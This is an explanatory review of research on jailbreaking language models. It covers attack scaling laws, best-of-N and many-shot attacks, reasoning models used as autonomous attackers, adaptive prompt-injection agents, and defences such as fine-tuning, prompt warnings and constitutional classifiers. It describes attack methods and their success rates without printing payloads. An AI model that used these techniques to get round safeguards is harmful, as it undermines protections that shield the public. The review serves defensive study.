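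Attackers' success rose almost linearly with their exam scores, with a correlation above 0.84. It fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Success also correlated with high scores on the exam's social science questions, which would make sense if these attacks depend on persuasion.

To combine the two trends, Panfilov and colleagues defined a capability gap:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(s) = log(s / (1 − s))

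The logit stretches the scale near 0 and 1. Going from 90% to 95% on the exam counts for almost four times as much as going from 50% to 55%. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the results for each target:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^−(k·gap + b))

The success rate rises from near 0% when the attacker is much weaker than the target to near 100% when it is much stronger. Between these extremes, a small change in the capability gap changes the success rate a lot. The constant k sets how steep the curve is, and b sets the success rate when the two are evenly matched.

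### A forecast for human attackers

The formula forecasts how well human attackers will do against future models. Panfilov and colleagues treated a human attacker as a model that scores 89.8% on the exam and used k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. The table applies these values to targets with different scores.

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted success of a human attacker |
|---|---|
| 60% | 91% |
| 70% | 82% |
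| 80% | 64% |
| 90% | 30% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 98% | 2% |

The forecast assumes that people follow the same curve as language models, that an exam score captures their skill at manipulation, and that this skill stays fixed. But people can learn from each other's jailbreaks and use AI to write new ones. The forecast also assumes that future targets will follow the curve fitted to past ones, but the fits were weak for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were two of the strongest models of 2025, so they are the most relevant to that assumption.

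Capability is also harder to measure near the top of the scale. Raising the exam score from 95% to 98% lowers the predicted success rate from 11% to 2%, but a few badly written questions could account for much of that three-point difference.

### Capability or safety training

Four early Llama models resisted attacks better than expected from their exam scores, as Llama 2 did in the overload tests by Dong and colleagues.

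Strong safety training, which MMLU-Pro does not measure, could explain these exceptions. It could also explain why success falls as the target's score rises, because newer models tend to be both more capable and better trained to refuse. Ren and colleagues found correlations in the opposite direction, but these also did not separate capability from safety training.

The finding that more capable attackers do better is more robust. When several attackers face the same target, the target's safety training is the same for all of them, so it cannot explain their different results.

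Panfilov and colleagues also did not test many-shot attacks, which take little skill once someone has collected the examples and rely on the target's ability to learn from them. Persuading a model takes more skill, and a more capable target may recognize a clumsy attempt. Greater capability could therefore make a model both harder to persuade and easier to attack with many shots.

### Reasoning models as attackers

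Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, tested how well reasoning models attack other models without human help. Four reasoning models held ten-turn conversations with nine target models to try to get answers to 70 harmful requests. Three models, two of which were also targets, scored each reply from 0 to 5. An attack counted as successful only if it scored 5, which was reserved for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

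The headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests succeeded for at least one pair of models. The share of individual replies that received the maximum score was much lower, at only 7.9% even for cybercrime, the category in which the attackers did best. The attacks still had a clear effect, since no target gave a top-scoring answer to more than 4.3% of the requests when the researchers asked directly.

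Results depended heavily on both the attacking model and the target. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 got a top-scoring answer from at least one target for 90% of the requests, compared with 87% for Grok 3 Mini, 71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 13% for Qwen3 235B. Among the targets, Claude 4 Sonnet gave such an answer to 3% of the requests, Llama 3.1 70B to 33%, GPT-4o to 61% and DeepSeek-V3 to 90%.

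General capability doesn't fully explain an attacker's success. Qwen3 235B often revealed its strategy to the target, or became confused about its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes recognised that it had succeeded and withdrew on ethical grounds. An attacker model also has to be willing to attack and able to keep to its role, which exam scores don't measure.

### What repeated attempts achieve

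Attackers can also make up for a lack of skill by trying more often. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, sent models up to 10,000 random variations of each of 159 HarmBench requests and counted a request as successful if any variation got a harmful answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests when each was sent once, unaltered. The success rate against it rose to 41% after 100 variations and 78% after 10,000. After 10,000 variations, the rate was 89% for GPT-4o and 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

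The attack relied largely on chance. When the researchers resubmitted a successful variation, it worked again only about 20% of the time. A model can therefore refuse a request almost every time and still offer little protection against someone who can automate the attempts.

More attempts also give the judge more chances to record a false success. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, a request that never succeeds still has a 63% chance of being counted as a success within 1,000 attempts. For this reason, Hughes and colleagues checked the flagged answers by hand.

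More capable models were sometimes harder to jailbreak. In a version of the attack that put the requests in images, with up to 7,200 attempts, the success rate was 56% for GPT-4o and 67% for GPT-4o-mini. It was 25% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 46% for the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models in each pair come from the same developer, but their safety training may have differed.

The success rates roughly followed a power law in the number of attempts N:

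−log(success rate) = a·N^(−b)

The value of a determines the success rate on the first attempt, and b determines how quickly further attempts help. With the invented values a = 3 and b = 0.3, the success rate is 5% after one attempt, 47% after 100 and 83% after 10,000. Hughes and colleagues fitted the law to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the success rate after 10,000. For text, the predictions were off by 4.4 percentage points on average, and they were consistently too low for the models that ended with the highest success rates.

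### Why a power law appears

The power law is surprising, because repeated attempts at a single request should produce a different curve. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N

The chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, which is much faster than a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this for individual requests in the data from Hughes and colleagues, and showed that the power law comes from averaging over requests of very different difficulty.

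Suppose a test has four requests, whose chances of success on a single attempt are 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%:

| Attempts | 10% request | 1% request | 0.1% request | 0.01% request | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 3% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 19% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 91% |

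An attack on a single request goes from nearly certain to fail to nearly certain to succeed as the number of attempts increases about a hundredfold. The average success rate across requests rises much more gradually, because harder requests take more attempts than easier ones.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of requests with a very small p is proportional to p^(b−1). A smaller b means more of the requests are nearly impossible, so the exponent depends on the choice of requests as well as the model. The theory also explains why Llama 3 8B did not follow the law in the earlier experiments. Every request succeeded within the allowed number of attempts, so no tail of very hard requests slowed the average down.

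### Predicting a determined attacker's success

Testing every model thousands of times is expensive, so researchers try to extrapolate from fewer attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the requests' single-attempt success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If n is the number of attempts already made, their preferred estimate is

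failure rate after N attempts = failure rate after n attempts × (n/N)^α

The exponent α comes from the spread of results across requests. If half the requests are still failing after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 20% should still be failing after 1,000. Predictions made this way from 100 attempts were off by an average of 1.66 points at 1,000 attempts, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

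Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random variation did worse than a specially trained attack when each had one attempt, but better when each had 15. A developer who ranks attacks by their success on a single attempt may therefore focus on defending against the wrong one.

A fixed power law may be only an approximation. Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the exponent slowly increases with the number of attempts, so failures eventually become rarer than a fixed law predicts. That would fit the forecasts by Hughes and colleagues that underestimated attack success. His model used results from up to 100 variations to predict success at 10,000. However, he tested it on five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding noise to their internal representations of the prompt, which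 an outside attacker cannot do on a commercial service.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that injected adversarial prompts can change the growth in success from polynomial to exponential. Biroli disputes how to interpret this faster rise, and calculations in that paper suggest that the change could come from using a limited set of requests. In the four-request example, only the hardest request remains after 10,000 attempts, so the average then follows that request's exponential curve. A larger test set would contain even harder requests and postpone the change.

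*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* instead describes success with an exponential curve that levels off as the attacker uses more computing resources. A power law can fit the same results from a modest number of attempts, so the choice of curve matters most for attackers with very large computing budgets. A power law implies that every request will eventually succeed, while under a curve that levels off, some requests may never succeed.

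### Attempts and shots

The power law for attempts looks much like the one for shots, but shots and attempts affect success differently. Adding a shot makes the prompt longer and changes the probability that the model assigns to a harmful answer. Making another independent attempt raises the attacker's overall chance of success only by adding another try, without changing the model or the probability that each try succeeds.

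The two laws also average differently. The law for shots averages the logarithms of the answers' probabilities, so a single very improbable answer can raise the result considerably. The law for attempts uses the logarithm of the average success rate. The two exponents cannot be compared, and a model could have a steep curve for shots and a shallow one for attempts.

An attacker can use shots to raise the chance of success on each attempt and then try repeatedly. Hughes and colleagues found that a many-shot prompt cut the number of attempts needed for a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6,000 to 274. A context window too small for a fully effective many-shot attack may therefore still fit one that works occasionally, which is enough for an attacker who keeps trying.

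### Attackers that learn from failure

A capable attacker can use the target's reply to adjust its next attempt instead of trying at random. The most recent experiments with such attackers mainly test prompt injection, where the target has to ignore an untrusted instruction. The success rates may not apply to jailbreaks, where the target has to refuse its own user.

In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that, with the same number of queries to the target, an attacker that could revise its attack after each reply succeeded more often than one that made independent attempts, and its advantage grew with the number of queries. They also trained a specialised attacker, GPT-Red, against defenders that were learning at the same time. In scenarios from a public competition, GPT-5.5 roughly matched human attackers when it could write only one attack per scenario.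 GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than either.

This kind of training can make a model much better at attacking without a matching rise in its exam score, so the capability gap would underestimate the danger. OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 to resist attacks, which could make a target safer without raising its exam score.

Repeated attempts still help attackers against GPT-5.6 Terra. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), a trained attacker succeeded 18.3% of the time with one attempt and 45.0% with ten. If every scenario had been equally difficult and the attempts independent, ten attempts would have succeeded about 87% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues' account would predict this shortfall if some scenarios were much harder than others. Increasing the target's reasoning effort from low to high reduced the ten-attempt success rate only slightly, from 48.4% to 43.6%.

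*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) partly tests the forecast about human attackers. It reports that attacks people wrote in the GraySwan Arena, a public competition, now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But these are existing attacks reused on new models, and people attacking the new models directly might do better.

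Kurakin and colleagues used teams of cooperating AI agents to attack Gemini and several open-weight models in 100 simulated tasks. The attackers tried to make the target take a harmless action unrelated to its task, so that it could not pass the test just by recognising danger. Every target became less resistant as the attacking model became more capable, including models that human attackers could hardly break. A capable target is not necessarily hard to attack, since Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 showed little resistance despite their high scores on capability benchmarks.

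## Defences against many-shot attacks

An attacker who can add shots, retry and combine jailbreaks is hard to defend against. In the power law NLL = C·n^(−α) + K, training can raise the intercept C, lower the exponent α or raise the floor K. Developers can also screen inputs and outputs without changing the model.

The earlier invented example shows how much more a change in the exponent matters. It assumed C = 2, α = 0.5, no floor, and an attacker aiming for a negative log-likelihood of 0.25.

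| Situation | C | α | Shots needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2 | 0.5 | 64 |
| Training doubles C | 4 | 0.5 | 256 |
| A second jailbreak then cuts C to 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 16 |
| Training lowers α instead | 2 | 0.1 | about 1.07 billion |
| A second jailbreak then cuts C to 1 | 1 | 0.1 | about 1.05 million |

Doubling C quadruples the attacker's work, but the second jailbreak more than cancels the gain. This is a realistic worry because Anil and colleagues found that, for requests about illegal or regulated goods, adding another jailbreak to a many-shot prompt raised the rate of harmful answers at every length they tried. With the lower exponent, the second jailbreak also helps the attacker, but a million shots of 270 tokens each would fill 270 context windows of a million tokens.

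### What safety training changes

Anil and colleagues measured the curves at several points during ordinary safety training, first while the model learned from example dialogues and then during reinforcement learning. The intercept rose and the exponent stayed about the same. Harmful answers became less likely when the prompt contained no shots, but adding shots still made them more likely.

They also checked whether the rise in the intercept was an artefact. Reinforcement learning can make a model's probabilities more extreme, much as lowering its "temperature", the setting that controls randomness, would. That alone could make any prepared answer less probable. Raising the temperature back up lowered the intercept, but by only a small part of the increase from training.

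Raising the intercept can still greatly increase the number of shots an attacker needs. Multiplying C by a factor f multiplies that number by f^(1/α), which is large when α is small. On the malicious-use set, the negative log-likelihood fell by less than a third between 1 and 64 shots, so the exponent was well below 0.5. With a hypothetical α of 0.05, raising C by 10% would make the attacker use almost seven times as many shots. Anil and colleagues accept that raising the intercept might be a sufficient defence for a model with a limited context window.

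The researchers then trained models on the attack. Each fine-tuning prompt contained up to ten question-and-answer pairs, which could be harmless or harmful, but the final answer was always harmless. In a separate experiment on a smaller Claude 2.0 model, they replaced the usual harmful requests in reinforcement learning with many-shot prompts, so the model lost reward whenever the attack worked.

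Both methods raised the intercept but left the exponent and the floor K largely unchanged. In the reinforcement learning experiment, devoting up to half the training prompts to the attack made no qualitative difference. Anil and colleagues concluded that such training would not protect a model against attacks of arbitrary length, although they trained on at most 10 shots and tested the fine-tuned model on at most 30.

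### Refusals and warnings in the prompt

A developer can also add text to each prompt before the model processes it. Anil and colleagues tested two such additions on Claude 2.0. The first was the In-Context Defense, which Wei, Wang and colleagues had proposed alongside their attack. It puts examples of refusals before the user's text. Putting 20 refusals before a 205-shot attack reduced the success rate only from 61% to 54%. The second addition, a warning about possible tricks before the prompt and a short reminder after it, cut the success rate to 2%.

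The paper's main text presents these as results for deception requests, while the appendix describes 256 questions from all the harm categories. The appendix is probably right, because the attack's success rate on Claude 2.0 at 205 shots was 73% for deception but averaged 59% over the four categories, which is close to the 61% here.

The Bayesian account would predict the refusals' weak effect. If one refusal offsets about one compliant answer as evidence of whether the speaker is compliant, 20 refusals cancel 20 shots and leave the attacker with the equivalent of 185. A developer could add more refusals to match longer attacks, but Anil and colleagues consider it impractical to keep adjusting the defence this way.

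The warning is harder to explain in these terms because it contains no examples. It may work by reminding the model of the rule just before the model answers. It kept the attack's success rate low at every length tested, from 8 shots to 205, but without negative log-likelihoods there is no way to tell whether it changed the intercept or the exponent. Anil and colleagues left its effect on harmless requests to future work and did not report tests against attackers who adapted to it.

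### Does a defence have to damage in-context learning?

Anil and colleagues expect it to be hard to weaken many-shot attacks without also weakening harmless in-context learning, because the two may share a mechanism. Even if they do, a model could keep the mechanism and learn not to apply it to harmful requests, just as a model can know chemistry and refuse to explain how to make a poison.

The targeted fine-tuning experiment offers some support for this reply because it shows that the two slopes can change separately. After enough training, examples of harmless answers no longer made further harmless answers more probable, while examples of harmful answers were as effective as before. A defender needs the slope for harmful answers to flatten, but only the slope for harmless answers did, probably because the model already gave harmless answers and had nothing left to learn from the examples.

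### A later study that flattened the curve

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* is a more direct test. One of its two authors, Nina Panickssery, also worked on the original study. The experiments used a single model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and combined two defences.

The first defence was input cleaning. Chat models use special tokens to mark the start of each user and assistant turn, and a company that hosts the model can strip these tokens from user input. The attacker then has to invent labels for the two speakers.

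The second defence was fine-tuning on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot prompts with 8 to 65 shots that ended in a refusal or a polite answer. Half of these used the standard markers and half used invented labels. The rest were ordinary conversations, plus a few number-sequence puzzles meant to preserve in-context learning.

The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the model's answer inappropriate. Each figure is based on 100 prompts with 48 shots, or 28 for the third harmful set. The first harmful set and the insults came from the same sources as the training data.

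| Test set | No defence | Input cleaning | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests 1 | 44% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Harmful requests 2 | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful requests 3 | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Insults | 96% | 73% | 0% | 1% |

Input cleaning alone was enough for the harmful requests but not for the insults. The researchers suspect it worked partly because the model was weak and could not interpret the invented labels. In the original study, altered labels seemed to make the attack on Claude 2.0 more effective. Input cleaning may therefore protect less as models become more capable.

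Fine-tuning worked on all four sets and changed the exponent. On three of them, the negative log-likelihood no longer fell with more shots. On the first harmful set it still fell, and the researchers projected that the fine-tuned model would start to comply at around 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. They put the model's context window at 8,192 tokens, about a quarter of that length, but Kim and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. If the projection is right, the defence would fail on this set at a length the model can handle.

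The researchers attribute their different result to the invented labels in the training data, without which the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond what it had seen. The number of shots may matter as much. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 shots and tested on up to 30, so they measured the slope mostly beyond the lengths used in training. The later team trained on up to 49 or 65 shots and tested on up to 48, which kept their measurements almost entirely within the training range. The two results could both be correct if training flattens the curve only up to about the longest prompt it includes. The later team suggests training on longer attacks if the slope returns, but did not test this.

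Neither study compared this defensive training across model sizes, so it is unknown whether larger models would learn the defence from fewer examples, as they did in the adversarial training by Howe and colleagues.

### What happened to harmless learning

To test whether the fine-tuned model could still do useful in-context learning, the researchers gave it rows of 16 ones and zeros, each followed by a matching row of the words "odds" and "evens". The prompt had up to 64 examples and no instructions, so the model could learn the task only from the examples. It did essentially as well as the original model.

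The fine-tuned model also kept its other abilities. It was less likely than the original to refuse harmless requests that sounded harmful, and its score on a standard conversation benchmark did not change significantly. It did somewhat worse in long, harmless conversations, where judges preferred the original model's answers 52% to 59% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 18% to 23%, depending on the judge and the set. Neither model gave an inappropriate answer, and the difference seems to have been stylistic.

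Training can weaken the attack considerably without a general loss of in-context learning, at least on this model and at these lengths. However, the evidence that the model can still learn from harmless examples comes from only one simple task, which resembles the number puzzles in the training data and has nothing in common with a harmful request. A harder test would use legitimate tasks with harmful text in the examples, such as teaching a model to label threats for a moderation team, because this kind of training seems most likely to damage performance on those tasks.

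The researchers also tried a cruder method, adding vectors to the model's internal activations to help it distinguish its own words from the user's. Every version was either too weak to stop the attack or also disrupted ordinary in-context learning, which is the damage the shared-mechanism argument predicts. The researchers suspect that the vectors acted as noise, in which case the failure is weak evidence for a shared mechanism.

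*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes Meta's 2024 mitigation as effective against even 256-shot attacks. Meta tested it on two benchmarks called "Many-shot" and "DocQA". That claim is hard to reconcile with the results above, in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from the same family, gave inappropriate answers to 44% of one set of harmful requests at 48 shots without an added defence. Differences in the requests and the judges may explain the conflict.

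### Screening prompts and answers

If a consumer chat product doesn't let users write the assistant's turns, it blocks only the basic version of the attack, since altered formats also work. A shorter context window would limit the number of shots, but Anil and colleagues reject this option because it makes the model less useful.

A stronger approach is to run separate classifiers that can block a prompt or stop an answer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained such a system at Anthropic. They wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. A model without safety training generated requests and answers from this list, and the researchers fine-tuned the classifiers on them. One classifier checks the prompt, and another scores the answer after every token and stops it if the score passes a threshold.

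The output classifier never sees the shots, so extra shots make the model more willing to answer without making the answer harder to catch. Let m be the probability that the classifier misses a particular harmful answer. The probability that the model writes the answer and it reaches the user is the model's probability multiplied by m, and its negative logarithm is

C·n^(−α) + K + log(1/m)

The classifier therefore raises the floor but does not change the intercept or exponent. If it misses one harmful answer in 20, the floor rises by 3.0, and at most 5% of attempts can get through, however many shots the attacker uses. This holds only while the miss rate m stays fixed. An attacker can try to raise m by making the model disguise its answer, so Sharma and colleagues also trained the input classifier to block prompts that set up a code.

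### What the early classifiers cost

Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a "universal" jailbreak of their prototype defence, meaning a single method that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An estimated 183 active participants spent about 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody submitted a method that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model gave. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai.

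None of the successful attacks was a many-shot attack. This is encouraging but indirect evidence of resistance to many-shot attacks, because attackers look for the weakest point. Here the weakest point was the grading, which they exploited with very long answers and questions reworded to sound almost innocent.

The researchers also replayed a random tenth of the attackers' prompts against other versions of the system. Attacks succeeded 14% of the time with safety training alone, 2% with an input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. Even a model with no safety training gave harmful answers only 16% of the time, because rewording had made many of the questions harmless.

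An improved version, aimed only at chemical weapons, was much more practical. It cut the success rate of a varied set of automated jailbreaks from 86% to below 5%, while raising refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and using 23.7% more computation than the model alone. In a separate test of five classifier sizes, larger classifiers consistently caught more attacks, so defenders also benefit from capability. Capability does not guarantee success, however, since the guard that matched its target still missed most requests in invented codes.

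Meta's filter for Llama 3 had a steeper trade-off. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that applying Llama Guard 3 to English prompts and answers cut violations by 86% but doubled the refusal rate for harmless requests. Checking only the answers cut violations by 75% and raised that rate by 25%.

### Cheaper and harder to evade

Testers later found two weaknesses in the first Anthropic design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request across harmless text and have the model reassemble it, or they could have the model disguise its answer so that it made no sense without the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, responded with an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer together with the prompt.

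To save compute, the researchers added a lighter first stage that checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a full classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal activations. The model computes these activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no compute. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier.

The table compares the designs. A "high-risk" weakness is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer. Computation is relative to the first design.

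| Design | Computation | High-risk weaknesses found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is relative to the computation used by the first design, not by the model itself. If the first design used about as much computation as Sharma and colleagues' improved system, the last design adds roughly 1% to the model's computation.

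The savings are clearer than the gain in security. If testers had found weaknesses at the same rate as in the first design, they would have found about four in 198,000 attempts on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The designs also protected different models, and the questions and rewards changed during testing. Cunningham and colleagues add that experts outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage classifier design, using automated tools and considerable effort.

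Evading the classifiers can also make the model's answers worse. Two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the answer lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. A plain many-shot attack largely preserves a model's accuracy, and attackers lose one of its main advantages when classifiers force them to use disguises.

These classifiers cover weapons of mass destruction, so they would not stop a many-shot attack that makes a model insult users or write propaganda. The researchers also cut prompts to 20,000 tokens in their tests on stored jailbreaks, which leaves room for only about 74 shots of 270 tokens each. The human testers were not limited to those shortened prompts, but their results do not show how often anyone tried hundreds of shots.

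### Safeguards on 2026 models

Anthropic has since put broader safeguards on more capable models. According to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), some queries to Fable 5 go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic tuned the safeguards conservatively, so they sometimes catch harmless requests. They trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That rate is not directly comparable with the 0.05% above, which counts single queries and covers fewer subjects.

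In its September 2026 system card for the next version, Anthropic reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch and no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin because the new model was better at cyberattacks, so its classifiers would still block some harmless requests. Safeguards can thus inconvenience ordinary users more when a model is more capable, even if it is no easier to jailbreak. The statement about critical jailbreaks covers attacks in general, with no separate result for many-shot or very long prompts.

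FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests safeguards, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The cost varied more than a hundredfold between models. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. The spread suggests that a developer's choice of safeguards matters a great deal, even among highly capable systems.

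### Models that anyone can download

External safeguards protect a model only while the developer or a host controls access to it. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and the company can offer Fable to everyone because of its cybersecurity and biology safeguards.

People who download an open-weight model can run it without any classifier, input cleaning or added warning. Defences trained into the weights come with the download, which is why *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* recommends fine-tuning for these models, but users can undo that training with more fine-tuning. Developers also cannot fix copies that people already have. *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's report on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, warns that a shared jailbreak for such a model can keep working indefinitely.

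Training alone can leave a model far more likely to give harmful help under attack than when asked directly. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that in FAR.AI's tests, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro gave harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests and up to 99.4% under attack.

Someone who controls a model's weights may not need a many-shot prompt, since they can fine-tune the model to remove its refusals. Defences against many-shot attacks are more useful when a company hosts an open-weight model for other people, because those users can only send prompts and the company can add the same kinds of classifiers that protect closed models.
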